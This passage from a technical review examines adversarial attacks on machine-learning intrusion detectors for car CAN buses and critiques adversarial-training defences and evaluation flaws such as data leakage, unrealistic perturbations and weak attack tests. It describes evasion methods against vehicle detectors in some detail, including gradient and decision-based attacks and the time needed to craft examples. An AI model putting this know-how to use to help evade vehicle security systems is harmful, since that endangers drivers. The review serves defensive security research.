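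A fixed test has the weakness that Tramèr and colleagues warned about. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) introduced a tool that combines known components into an attack suited to each defence. On 10 of 24 defences it found 3% to 51% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites complaints that AutoAttack's altered images are easy to spot and that its results depend on image resolution, but the paper reached nearly the same conclusions with AutoAttack as with FGSM and PGD.

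CAN research can adopt this leaderboard's practice of attacking the finished defence with every available method and publishing the clean figures beside the robust ones. It cannot use the leaderboard unchanged, because AutoAttack searches within a numerical budget, which suits CAN frames poorly, and does not check that an altered payload still affects the car.

### Five questions to ask of a CAN study

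1. Did the researchers attack the defended model itself? Adversarial examples made on the undefended detector test only whether the defence stops old examples. Retraining moves the boundary between normal and malicious, and an attacker will look for the gaps in the new one.
2. Did they try kinds of attack that the defence had not seen? A detector trained on FGSM examples may learn to recognise FGSM. It should also face stronger searches such as PGD, and changes that its designers measured in some other way. Training on small changes to every pixel gives image models only limited protection against changes of other shapes, as Athalye and colleagues note.
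3. Did they report clean performance? A detector that labels every frame malicious will never miss an adversarial example. Robust performance on malicious frames means nothing without the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.
4. Did they keep training and test traffic truly separate? If the test contains frames or windows that the detector has all but seen before, good results may only show that it remembers them.
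5. Did they test other vehicles? Identifiers, signal layouts and timing differ from one model to the next, so results from one car may say little about another.

A study that fails one of these tests can still be useful, but it supports a narrower claim. For example, a study that tests a defence only against stored examples on one car does not show whether the defence would withstand new attacks or work on other cars.

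### Weak data

Questions 4 and 5 are hard to answer well because the public recordings are poor. When Verma and colleagues first circulated their guide in 2020, they knew of only six public CAN datasets with labelled attacks. In all six, the only real attacks on real vehicles added frames, which a simple timing check can usually catch. Researchers had made the subtler attacks by editing recordings or generating artificial traffic, so nobody knew whether they would have affected a car. Verma and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 17 papers, only six of which tested a detector on real attacks in real traffic.

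They complain that researchers often test sophisticated detectors on attacks too crude to need them, and cite two of their own earlier papers as examples. Even a trivial detector would score highly on such data, so a high score is weak evidence that a detector is good. Tests of defences have the same problem. A detector that recognises an attack from its flood of extra frames may keep catching it after someone alters the payloads, without being robust in any interesting sense.

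In the Car-Hacking dataset, the car was being driven during the normal recordings but not during the attack recordings, which Verma and colleagues confirmed by decoding some of its signals. A detector trained on the normal recordings and tested on the attack recordings could therefore score well partly by telling a parked car from a moving one. Trimming the files cannot fix this. The Survival dataset has only 60 to 90 seconds of normal traffic per car, which is probably too little to train on and certainly too little to measure false alarms.

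The ROAD dataset contains about three hours of normal traffic, and the car was being driven during the attacks. However, the data come from a single car, and the masquerade attacks are simulated.

Some researchers balance their data artificially, discarding normal frames or duplicating malicious ones until the two classes are equal. This can help a classifier learn from rare attacks, but in a test it inflates the share of alarms that are genuine. If a detector misses 1% of malicious frames and raises false alarms on 1% of normal ones, 99% of its alarms are genuine in a balanced test. That share falls to 77% when 3.2% of frames are malicious, as in Hossain and Moriano's data, and to 1% when one frame in 10,000 is malicious.

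Scoring windows of frames has a similar effect, because one forged frame is enough to make a whole window malicious. In *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, a benchmark of five detectors on seven CAN datasets, Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026) warn that this can inflate performance. Their results also show that a high F1 can be misleading. On one dataset, a detector scored an F1 of 0.80 with an MCC of exactly 0, which is what a detector would get by labelling everything malicious in a test where two thirds of the items are malicious. They had meant to include a sixth, widely cited detector, but found that its paper had apparently swapped the counts of true positives and true negatives, an error its authors confirmed.

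The benchmark's main finding is about how far results on one dataset carry over to another. The table shows each detector's best and worst MCC.

| Detector | Best MCC (dataset) | Worst MCC (dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| FlowNGram (order of identifiers) | 0.996 (DAGA) | 0.00 (OTIDS) |
| MBA-OCSVM (traffic statistics) | 0.963 (Car-Hacking) | 0.10 (DAGA) |
| AssocRules (relations between messages) | 0.979 (Car-Hacking) | 0.00 (OTIDS) |
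| CANet (signal autoencoder) | 0.859 (SynCAN) | 0.17 (ROAD) |
| CANShield (signal autoencoder) | 0.837 (SynCAN) | 0.12 (CrySyS) |

Each detector did well on the data from its original paper. Koltai and colleagues avoided heavy tuning, which may have lowered some detectors' scores, but they also set the thresholds to give the best F1, an advantage no detector would have on the road. None of these tests involved adversarial examples. If ordinary detection varies this much, a robustness figure from one dataset is weak evidence for claims about cars in general.

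Accuracy hides much of this variation. In *can-train-and-test* (2023), a collection of CAN recordings with several test subsets, a random forest trained once had 63% accuracy on one subset, where it caught every attack but flagged 38% of normal frames, and 99.8% on another, where it missed 98% of the attacks.

### Near-copies in the training and test sets

Many detectors classify a window of T consecutive frames. The stride s is the number of frames between the start of one window and the start of the next. If s is smaller than T, neighbouring windows overlap.

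A recording of 1,000 frames, with window length T = 20 and stride s = 1, yields 981 windows, and each shares 19 of its 20 frames with the next. Suppose a researcher shuffles the windows and puts 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. The chance that both neighbours of a given test window are also in the test set is about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. So about 96% of the test windows share 19 of their 20 frames with at least one training window.

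Splitting the windows in time order instead gives 785 training windows and 196 test windows. The last training window ends at frame 804, so the first 19 test windows still share frames with it. They make up about 10% of the test set here, but would make up much less in a long recording. Setting s = 20 removes all shared frames. *ST-GAT* (2026), which describes a detector for computer networks, does this.

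Even windows that share no frames can be almost the same if they are a second apart, because speed and engine temperature change slowly. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, where readings also change slowly, reports that random splits can give a substantially higher F1 than splits by time. The gap grows with the length of the window. The review adds that a split by time can still leak information, for instance when researchers choose the threshold using test data. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) also calls for all training traffic to come before all test traffic. A stricter approach is to put each recording entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, as *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) does for traffic from connected devices.

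Leakage between training and test data can also affect detectors that look at one frame at a time. Hossain and Moriano shuffled individual frames from all their recordings before splitting them 70/30, so forged frames from the same few seconds of an attack could end up in both sets.

For adversarial training, the order of steps matters even more. The researcher should split the data first, then make adversarial examples separately for the training and test sets. If the researcher makes them before the split, the detector may train on an altered version of one window and be tested on an altered version of its neighbour, in which case it will look robust because it has memorised the answer.

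### Whether to assume that the attacker knows the detector

Athalye and Tramèr both judged defences against attackers with full knowledge of the model. There is a reasonable case against requiring this for cars. Manufacturers do not publish their detectors, and Longari and colleagues consider black-box attackers more realistic, associating white-box access with insiders or a deep compromise of the system. In their experiments, surrogate attacks also did much less damage than white-box attacks. A white-box test could lead a manufacturer to reject a defence that would have stopped most real attackers, or to accept more false alarms to guard against a threat that may never appear.

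Secrecy is hard to maintain because anyone can buy the car and try to copy the firmware, the software stored on its control computers. An attacker who fails at that can still use a surrogate model. Longari and colleagues report that black-box attacks reduced detection performance by up to 43%, compared with up to 60% when attackers had the detector itself. However, their surrogates had an advantage because they learned from the target's own car.

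Athalye and colleagues propose testing a defence against an attacker who at least knows the model's architecture and how its designers trained it, and who can submit inputs and see the answers. An attacker on a car's CAN bus gets this feedback if the detector lights a warning on the dashboard, but not if it sends its alarms only to the manufacturer.

White-box tests are also useful even if such an attacker is unlikely. An attacker with full access can do anything that a less informed one can, so if a surrogate attack beats the white-box attack, the white-box search was too weak. Running both attacks can expose this mistake. If a study runs only a surrogate attack and the attack fails, the detector may be robust, or the surrogate may have been a poor match for the detector.

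## Retraining detectors on stored adversarial examples

The most direct answer to an evasion attack is to train the detector on the traffic that fooled it. This is the simplest form of adversarial training, and it takes four steps:

1. Train the detector on labelled traffic as usual. Call the resulting parameters θ₀.
2. Attack that detector with a method such as FGSM or BIM. Each training input xᵢ, with label yᵢ, yields an altered version xᵢ′ = A(xᵢ, θ₀), where A stands for the attack.
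3. Store each altered input with its original label. A forged message that now evades the detector keeps the label "malicious".
4. Train again on the original and the stored inputs together, which means looking for the parameters

θ₁ = argmin_θ Σᵢ [ J(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + J(θ, xᵢ′, yᵢ) ]

The weakness is in step 2. The stored examples depend on θ₀ and stay fixed while training moves the parameters to θ₁. A low loss on them does not guarantee a low loss on A(xᵢ, θ₁), the examples the same attack would produce against the new detector.

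Suppose a forged speed reading jumps suddenly and disagrees with the engine speed. The first detector relies mostly on the jump, so the attack smooths the jump and leaves the disagreement. Retraining on these examples makes the detector rely on the disagreement, and it then catches all of them. An attacker who repeats the search against the new detector will reduce the disagreement instead. Methods that generate new examples at every training step, such as the one in Marchiori and Conti's *CANEDERLI*, are meant to address this weakness but require more computation.

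Researchers began applying the procedure to CAN detectors at about the same time as to detectors for ordinary network traffic. Debicha, Dricot and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested it on NSL-KDD, a 2009 collection of computer-network records with 41 features each. Their neural network was 99.61% accurate on unaltered records. FGSM cut this to 14.13%, and BIM and PGD cut it to 8.85%. They then mixed PGD examples into the training data in shares from 30% to 90%.

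The retrained networks withstood small changes better, but a strong enough attack still lowered their accuracy considerably. Training on larger changes helped up to a point, but raising the share of adversarial examples helped at only one of the strengths Debicha and colleagues tried. Accuracy on clean records fell slightly. Debicha and colleagues believed they were the first to test adversarial training on an intrusion detector, but a group at the University of South Florida had posted a study of a vehicle detector in August 2020.

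### A recurrent detector for brake-related messages

*An Adversarial Attack Defending System for Securing In-Vehicle Networks* (Li, Lin and Xiong, 2020) uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network as its detector. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. The detector reads ten seconds of traffic, consisting of 20 signals that the engine and power-steering computers send to the anti-lock, parking-brake and stability-control computers, and labels the whole window normal or malicious.

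Later papers disagree on whether the study concerned CAN signals or in-vehicle Ethernet. The data are CAN signals, which Li and colleagues decoded from HCRL's raw recording of a Kia Soul using a public file of Kia signal layouts. The Ethernet label probably comes from the detector they copied. Khan, Chowdhury and colleagues designed it in *Long Short-Term Memory Neural Networks for False Information Attack Detection* (2019) for a car with an Ethernet backbone, in which adapters repack CAN frames as Ethernet frames, but they also trained it on CAN recordings from a Kia Soul.

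Li and colleagues cut the drive into 1,894 windows, each starting one second after the last. In half of the windows, chosen at random, they overwrote one second of readings with random values from the signals' normal ranges. The LSTM distinguished forged windows from unaltered ones with 99.47% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 1.58% under FGSM and 0.53% under BIM.

These percentages fit a test set of 190 windows, one more than the paper states. The detector therefore classified 189 windows correctly before the attack, three under FGSM and one under BIM. About half of the windows contained only normal traffic, so the attacks must have caused false alarms on normal windows as well as hiding forged ones.

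Li and colleagues retrained the detector in rounds. In each round they picked 200 training windows at random, made an altered version of each, and added these to a growing store. They then drew 200 examples from the store and trained the detector on those and the 200 originals. Accuracy stopped fluctuating after about 62 rounds against FGSM and 56 against BIM. They report that neither attack could reduce the retrained detector's performance, and that it detected adversarial attacks with over 99% accuracy.

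The recovery is less conclusive than it looks. Li and colleagues do not say whether they generated the examples in later rounds from the original detector or the latest one. If they used the original, the final test has the weakness described above. They also tried only FGSM and BIM, which repeats FGSM in smaller steps, so they did not show how the retrained detector would perform against a different kind of attack.

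The attack's budget is another problem. *Statistical Detection of Adversarial examples in Blockchain-based Federated Forest In-vehicle Network Intrusion* (2022), a later paper on CAN detection, objects that Li and colleagues allowed changes ten times larger than its own maximum, which the CAN specification may forbid. The two limits are not directly comparable, because the later paper altered features based on cycles of identifiers and Li and colleagues altered decoded signals. The objection still has force because some of the 20 signals are two-bit fields that can only run from 0 to 3, and the budget was wider than that whole range. Li and colleagues clipped each altered value to stay close to the original, but this does not keep it within the range the signal can express. The 20 signals also include a message counter and a checksum, which Longari and colleagues left out of their search.

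### Keeping only the hardest examples

Five years later, two of the three researchers and new colleagues reused the Kia recording, the 20 signals and the division into windows in *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025). They added DeepFool and their own variant of it, which looks for smaller changes, to test retrained detectors against attacks missing from the training data.

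They also changed which examples they stored, keeping a new adversarial example only if the detector's confidence in the correct label was below 0.5. With two possible labels, these are the examples that the detector gets wrong. Easy examples contribute little to training, because the loss on them is already close to zero. The table gives the percentage of test windows that each detector labelled correctly.

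| Examples used in retraining | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | DeepFool variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 37 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM, all | 97.89 | 99.47 | 96.32 | 63.68 | 65.26 |
| FGSM, hardest only | 99.47 | 99.47 | 99.47 | 98.95 | 99.47 |
| BIM, all | 99.47 | 97.89 | 99.47 | 25.26 | 14.74 |
| BIM, hardest only | 99.47 | 99.47 | 99.47 | 93.16 | 94.21 |

In the row for ordinary retraining on BIM examples, the detector was nearly perfect on clean traffic, BIM and FGSM. Testing only on these, as Li and colleagues did, would have suggested that retraining had fixed it. Under DeepFool, however, it labelled only about a quarter of the windows correctly, which is worse than guessing on a test set that is about half normal.

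Selecting the hardest examples raised accuracy against DeepFool from 63.68% to 98.95% after FGSM retraining, and from 25.26% to 93.16% after BIM retraining. Each of the 190 test windows accounts for about half a percentage point, so the first gain is 67 windows, too many to be an accident of which windows were in the test. The figures between 97.89% and 99.47% differ by three windows or fewer, which is too little to support Dang and colleagues' conclusion that their method involves only a minimal trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

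The large gains are harder to interpret. DeepFool has no perturbation budget, so given enough steps it should be able to change the label of almost any input. When it fails on 188 of 190 windows, it is more likely that the search got stuck than that the detector has no nearby errors. Athalye and colleagues list the failure of an attack with an unlimited budget as one sign of hidden gradients. DeepFool is more informative as a measure of how far an input has to move before its label changes. Dang and colleagues report these distances for attacks on a detector that the attacks fooled up to 99% of the time, evidently the unprotected one, but not for the retrained detectors.

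Retraining may also not be the only cause of the gains. As part of the defence, Dang and colleagues added FGSM and BIM noise to the test inputs to disrupt the attacker's changes. They do not report how the detectors perform without this step. Both methods need a label to compute the loss, and on the road nobody knows the correct label of an incoming message. They do not state which label they used. If it was the correct one, the noise could have carried information about the answer.

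The versions of FGSM and BIM in the table are also the weaker ones. Dang and colleagues ran each method in two forms, one that limits the change to each value and one that limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The robustness test used the Euclidean forms, which succeeded 63% and 68% of the time against the unprotected detector, compared with 99% for the other forms.

None of the attacks was limited to changes an attacker on the bus could make. Each of the 20 signals arrives about 100 times a second, so a ten-second window holds about 20,000 values, about 2,000 of them in the forged second. On average the attacks altered between 2,700 and 18,000 values per window, so they must have rewritten genuine messages from before or after the forgery. An attacker who only adds or alters forged frames cannot do that. This makes the test harsher than reality in one respect, and it means the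 detector trained on examples no real attacker would produce.

### How much the overlapping windows matter

In these studies, each ten-second window shares nine seconds with the next. Both papers report using 1,516 windows for training, 189 for validation and 189 for testing. Neither says whether the researchers split the windows at random or in time order.

If the split was random, nearly every test window overlaps with a training window, and the leakage described earlier would inflate the clean figures. It would probably inflate the robust figures too, because the altered windows come from the same stretches of driving.

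If the split was in time order, the test windows do not overlap the training windows, but the 190 ten-second test windows start one second apart and so cover only 199 seconds of one drive in one car. That is equivalent to about 20 non-overlapping windows, which is little evidence for differences of a few points.

Khan and colleagues did report their data split, training on the first 350 seconds of their recording and testing on the remaining 187. Their detector had an accuracy of 95% and missed 13% of the malicious traffic. Li and colleagues present their own 99.47% as an improvement on this, but some of the difference may come from the split, and some from the attacks, because the two groups generated their forged values by different rules.

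### Four detectors and one source of examples

A group at the Swedish research institute RISE examined whether retraining works on detectors of different designs. Zenden, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Resilience of Machine Learning-Based IDS for Automotive Networks*, built four detectors and tested them on the Hyundai Sonata recordings from the Survival dataset:

- a small neural network that classifies one frame at a time
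- a majority vote among five simple classifiers, including a decision tree and a logistic regression
- a convolutional network, a design borrowed from image recognition, which reads the identifiers of 29 consecutive frames as if they were a picture
- a predictor built on an LSTM

The assumed attacker controls one ECU, watches how the detector responds to frames, and uses those responses to train a surrogate model. In the experiment, the small neural network served as the surrogate, and all the adversarial examples were made on it with a repeated form of FGSM. The surrogate was trained on the same data as the other three detectors. The assumed attacker has no access to that data, so the attack had an advantage it would not have in practice.

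Zenden and colleagues did more than Li and colleagues to keep the altered frames realistic. In flooding attacks, for example, altered frames had to keep their timing and high priority, because the attack depends on both. In attacks that forge payloads on chosen identifiers, only the payload could change.

The examples weakened the first three detectors. The small network was affected most, as one would expect when the attack targets it directly. The results appear only in charts, but Barletta, Caivano and colleagues later reported the loss of accuracy as about 40% in *Towards the Responsible/Trustworthy AI in Multi-Domain Operations for Cyber Social Security* (2025). The forged-payload examples fooled none of the other detectors. The convolutional network was unaffected because it reads only identifiers, which the attack did not change.

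Zenden and colleagues split the data at random into three parts. They trained the detectors on part A, altered part B and retrained on it, and tested on part C in both clean and altered form. They describe the effect of the adversarial examples after retraining as nearly negligible. However, the small network's false-alarm rate rose slightly, and the majority vote performed slightly worse on clean data. Even a small rise in false alarms matters when a detector judges every frame. The Kia recording contains about 1,950 frames a second, so an increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean about two more false alarms every second.

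Zenden and colleagues made the altered version of part C using the original small network, before any retraining, so the test never exposed the retrained detectors to an attack aimed at them. The stored examples were also similar, since the search changed mainly two input features in the flooding attacks and only seven in the forged-payload attacks. A retrained detector could do well on part C just by learning to ignore those few features, and a new search would then change others. Zenden and colleagues list attacks on the retrained models as future work.

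### Why the LSTM predictor resisted

Zenden and colleagues left the LSTM out of the retraining experiment because the altered frames did not evade it, and its performance even improved in the flooding attacks. They attribute this resistance to its use of the relations between consecutive frames. The small network takes a single frame as input, so the search altered each frame on its own, and the relations between frames still showed signs of the attack.

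Another possible explanation is that the LSTM measures only how far a frame is from the one it predicted, whereas the examples were designed to push frames across a classifier's boundary between normal and malicious. A change that fools the classifier doesn't tend to bring the frame closer to the LSTM's prediction, and may well move it further away. This would account for the improvement in the flooding attacks. Longari and colleagues similarly found that examples crafted on autoencoders became easier for predictors to catch.

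Neither explanation implies that recurrent detectors are robust. Li and colleagues' detector was also an LSTM, and its accuracy fell to almost zero when they attacked it directly. Longari and colleagues' predictors did much worse under white-box attack. Zenden and colleagues' LSTM was the weakest of the four detectors on clean flooding traffic and on the combined data, so it had less performance to lose. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that examples made on a single-frame classifier transfer poorly to a model that predicts sequences.

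### Attacks that need only the detector's answers

The attacks so far in this section follow a gradient, either the detector's own or a surrogate's. Barletta, Caivano and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Manipulation of CAN Bus IDS*, used two decision-based attacks, Boundary and HopSkipJump, which use only the label the detector gives each input. Boundary starts from an input the detector already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps after which it is still misclassified. HopSkipJump uses the labels of many nearby inputs to estimate which direction to move in. Because neither attack needs a gradient, both also work on decision trees.

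Both attacks reduced the detectors' weighted accuracy by about 70%, but they took very different amounts of time, so Barletta and colleagues considered Boundary more suitable for this setting. They recommend adversarial training as a countermeasure and found that it helped the random forest more than the other models. In an earlier study, the same group attacked tree-based CAN detectors with Zeroth Order Optimization, which estimates the gradient by changing inputs slightly and watching the output. This attack also caused a loss of about 70%, and the detectors improved after adversarial training.

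The group's 2025 paper examined whether a detector's design could slow such an attack. The time needed to make adversarial examples grew in proportion to the number of trees in a random forest. In gradient boosting, which adds trees one after another, it grew with the number of rounds, but XGBoost showed no such relation. For a forest of 91 trees, Barletta and colleagues estimated that making 92,270 examples on a desktop computer would take about 33 hours, or roughly 1.3 seconds each. That is far too slow to alter frames as they cross the bus, but only a minor obstacle for an attacker who can prepare the frames in advance. However, Longari and colleagues found that prepared sequences often stop working when the surrounding traffic changes.

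An attacker who can still see the detector's decisions after retraining can run Boundary or HopSkipJump again without knowing that the detector has changed, because these attacks need only those decisions.

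## Generating adversarial examples throughout training

Stored adversarial examples exploit the weaknesses of a detector that retraining then changes. Image researchers deal with this by attacking the current model at every step of training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max_{δ∈S} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

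J, θ, x and y mean the same as in the FGSM formula, and each pair of x and y comes from the data distribution D. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker can make, so the possible values of x + δ make up the allowed set C(x). In the inner max, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most. E averages that worst loss over the data, and in the outer min, the designer chooses parameters that make the average small. If the worst loss on an input is low enough, no change in S can fool the model on that input.

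Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network of useful size, so training approximates it:

1. Take a batch of labelled examples.
2. Run a few steps of PGD on each example against the current parameters.
3. Compute the loss on the altered inputs, with their original labels, and adjust θ to reduce it.
4. Take the next batch and attack again, now with the new θ.

Step 3 treats the altered inputs as fixed, even though they depend on θ. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions when the attack finds the true maximum. Neural networks do not meet those conditions, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

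Adversarial training with PGD depends on how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to find inputs with much higher loss. This evidence comes from images, where every pixel can change independently, and may not hold for payload bytes, which an attack must round to whole numbers.

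They also found that the method can fail in two ways. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to recognise those examples and had no robustness against PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every input the same label, even though they could learn the task from ordinary examples. The second failure matters for vehicles because a detector in a car may have to be small.

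The method also requires much more computation than standard training. Mądry and colleagues ran seven PGD steps per batch for their photograph classifier, and each step needs its own gradient calculation, so training took roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

### The trade-off between clean and robust performance

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training reduced that to 87.3% on unaltered images, and the network kept 45.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. On handwritten digits, an easier task, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than one percentage point, and the network kept 89.3% accuracy under attack.

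Accuracy under attack has improved a great deal since then, but robust models still lose clean accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison kept about 30 points more accuracy under attack than Mądry and colleagues' network, even though Bunzel used a stronger set of attacks. The average loss in clean accuracy was 7.6 points, almost the same as the 7.9 points that Mądry and colleagues lost.

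Some of the drawbacks of adversarial training come from the detection problem itself. Suppose a detector reads a single value, which lies between 0 and 50 in normal frames and between 60 and 100 in forged ones. If an attacker can shift a forged value by up to 5, a threshold of 52 still separates the two. If the attacker can shift it by up to 20, a forged 60 can become 40, which also occurs in normal frames, so the detector must either miss that frame or flag normal ones. Training against the larger shift lowers the threshold and raises the number of false alarms. A smaller shift can still require a more complicated boundary, which takes a larger network to learn.

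### CANEDERLI

Marchiori and Conti applied the method to the CAN bus. They trained a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and an LSTM on each of the three cars in the Survival dataset, nine detectors in total. They discarded frames until normal traffic and the three attack types were equally common. F1 scores on clean data were between 0.993 and 1.000.

They attacked each of nine detectors with FGSM, BIM, PGD and a version of FGSM that begins with a random step, using three perturbation budgets for each attack. This produced 108 sets of altered frames, and they tested every detector on every set. They then compared two defences. Fine-tuning continues training a finished detector on adversarial examples. Their own method, adaptive online adversarial training, generates new examples for every batch from the start of training. The network trains on the clean batch first, then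 on versions of it altered by each of the four attacks.

The table gives the average F1 scores. The clean scores for ordinary training are averages across the three cars.

| Network | Training | Clean | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Ordinary | 0.997 | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.246 |
| | Fine-tuning | 0.376 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.679 |
| | Online | 0.991 | 0.936 | 0.796 | 0.671 |
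| Convolutional | Ordinary | 0.996 | 0.462 | 0.440 | 0.374 |
| | Fine-tuning | 0.559 | 0.997 | 0.782 | 0.692 |
| | Online | 0.996 | 0.880 | 0.741 | 0.621 |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 0.997 | 0.254 | 0.294 | 0.283 |
| | Fine-tuning | 0.367 | 0.963 | 0.804 | 0.661 |
| | Online | 0.998 | 0.941 | 0.808 | 0.673 |

Fine-tuning did slightly better under attack in seven of the nine comparisons, but it ruined the detectors' performance on ordinary traffic. With four equally common labels, random guessing would score about 0.25. The online method almost fully preserved performance on ordinary traffic and lost between 0 and 0.12 F1 under attack.

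In the black-box scenario, the attacker has neither the target car's data nor the target model, so the altered frames come from a different car. Marchiori and Conti do not report how the detectors did on unaltered frames from other cars. Some of the drop in score from 0.936 to 0.671 may therefore come from the ordinary difficulty of moving a detector between vehicles rather than from the adversarial changes.

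It is also unclear whether anyone attacked the defended detectors directly. In the instructions published with Marchiori and Conti's code, the user generates attack files after ordinary training, then runs a script that performs and evaluates adversarial training. The instructions include no step for generating new attack files against the defended detectors. If the evaluation reused the old files, the "white-box" scores measure resistance to examples made against the detectors as they were before adversarial training.

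### A budget that grows during training

Marchiori and Conti increase the budget as training goes on, so that the network meets weak examples first and harder ones as it improves. They print the rule as

ε_i = ε_max · i / num_batches

and describe i as the epoch, meaning one full pass through the training data. Dividing an epoch number by a number of batches gives odd results. With 30 epochs, the length of their ordinary training, and 600 batches per epoch, the budget would never exceed 5% of its maximum, and the network would train on almost clean data throughout.

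The formula works if i counts batches. Viti (2025) re-implemented the method in a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *Adapt or Get Schooled*, and describes the budget as growing within each epoch. On that reading, the budget climbs from near zero to ε_max and restarts at each epoch. The first batches contain almost unaltered examples even in the final epoch, so the budget does not really follow the network's progress.

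### Faults in the altered frames

Viti found more serious problems in the code. The attack library that Marchiori and Conti used requires input values between 0 and 1 and clips its results to that range, but they did not rescale their inputs. Identifiers and length codes are whole numbers that can be far larger than 1, so an altered frame could end up with an identifier of 1 or less. The code also converted identifiers from hexadecimal to decimal by deleting the letters, which can give two different identifiers the same number.

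Each payload bit is 0 or 1, and all of Marchiori and Conti's perturbation budgets were below 0.5, so rounding an altered bit to the nearest valid value restores the original. The altered payloads therefore either cannot occur on a bus or, once rounded, are identical to the originals.

These faults would explain two odd patterns in the attack results. Averaged over the three networks, the single-step FGSM lowered F1 to 0.295 in the white-box scenario, while BIM, which repeats the same step, lowered it only to 0.362. Black-box attacks also did slightly more damage than white-box attacks, with FGSM lowering F1 to 0.251. Athalye and colleagues list both patterns as signs that an attack is not following the gradient properly. If the library overwrote most of the identifiers, the frames would have confused any detector, whichever model was used to generate them. Marchiori and Conti instead interpret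 the similar white-box and black-box results as strong attack transferability.

### Why retraining ruined one set of detectors and not another

Zenden and colleagues also retrained detectors on altered frames from the Survival dataset, which barely reduced performance on clean data. The two papers differ in several ways.

| | Zenden and colleagues | Marchiori and Conti |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Mainly the Hyundai Sonata | Hyundai Sonata, Kia Soul, Chevrolet Spark |
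| Labels | Normal, malicious | Normal and three attack types |
| Frames altered | Malicious only | Not stated |
| Fields altered | Limited by attack type in three of four tests | No limits stated |
| Altered values | Each kept within its own range | Forced between 0 and 1, according to Viti |
| Retraining data | An altered copy of a separate part of the data, with its normal frames unaltered | "Adversarial samples"; source not stated |
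| Clean performance afterwards | Slightly worse | F1 of 0.37 to 0.56 |

Zenden and colleagues' detectors continued to train on unmodified normal frames. Marchiori and Conti mention only adversarial samples in their description of fine-tuning, whereas their online method always includes the clean batch, and only the online method preserved clean performance. Debicha and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into clean training data in a study of computer-network traffic, and clean accuracy also fell only slightly. These results fit the idea that a detector needs clean examples during retraining, but neither CAN paper tested it.

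The altered frames also differed greatly in quality. Fine-tuning on frames with impossible identifiers and length codes could plausibly disturb a detector more than fine-tuning on valid ones. Neither paper tests this effect separately from the other differences, so the cause of the collapse remains unknown. Marchiori and Conti's recommendation against fine-tuning should not be taken as a general finding about CAN detectors.

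### A corrected version and a fixed teacher

Viti corrected the faults and compared ordinary training with two other methods. One, which Viti calls self-adaptive, was the repaired version of Marchiori and Conti's online method. The other, teacher-guided training, makes the adversarial examples on a separate detector, the teacher. The teacher has had ordinary training and does not change while the new detector, the student, learns from the examples.

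In both kinds of adversarial training the attack altered only the payload bytes of malicious frames, and it rounded them to valid values after every step. Identifiers and timing stayed the same. Normal frames stayed unaltered. The loss for one example was

[ J(θ, x, y) + Σ_{a∈A} J(θ, x′ₐ, y) ] / (1 + |A|)

where A is the set of attack methods, |A| is their number (four), and x′ₐ is the version of x that method a produced. For malicious traffic, the clean version thus counts for a fifth of the total.

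Teacher-guided training only partly follows the min–max formulation, because the adversarial examples are built to exploit the teacher's weaknesses rather than the student's. Mądry and colleagues warn that training on examples from similar networks does not protect a model against an attacker who runs PGD on the model itself. Viti argues that using a teacher makes training more stable, because a half-trained detector produces poor adversarial examples and its weaknesses keep changing.

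The data came from five cars, three in the Survival dataset and two in *can-train-and-test* (a Chevrolet Impala and a Subaru Forester). Viti split the Survival recordings in time order and used the official split for the other two cars. A fully connected network classified single frames, while a convolutional network and an LSTM classified windows of 40 frames. The published counts imply that the windows did not overlap, so the results avoid the leakage that affects several earlier studies.

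The next table shows how adversarial training affected the single-frame network on clean traffic. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate, then the missed-attack rate.

| Car | Ordinary | Self-adaptive | Teacher-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Sonata | 1.5% / 4.4% | 0.3% / 1.4% | 0.2% / 1.8% |
| Kia Soul | 0.6% / 45.7% | 0.2% / 3.4% | 0.2% / 3.3% |
| Chevrolet Spark | 0.003% / 13.9% | 2.1% / 0% | 2.3% / 0% |
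| Chevrolet Impala | 0% / 100% | 0.4% / 67.3% | 0% / 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10.2% / 84.9% | 9.6% / 86.0% | 2.3% / 72.8% |

On the Sonata and the Soul, adversarial training reduced both missed attacks and false alarms. On the Spark, the adversarially trained network detected every attack, but false alarms rose from 2 to more than 1,500 in about 73,000 normal frames. On the Impala, the ordinary network labelled every frame normal, and the teacher-guided network did the same because its teacher never detected an attack.

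Another reason the Impala and Forester results are coarse is that, for each car and attack type, Viti found only four distinct malicious payloads in the whole dataset, two for training and two for testing. A detector that looks at payloads will therefore tend to catch both test payloads, one or neither.

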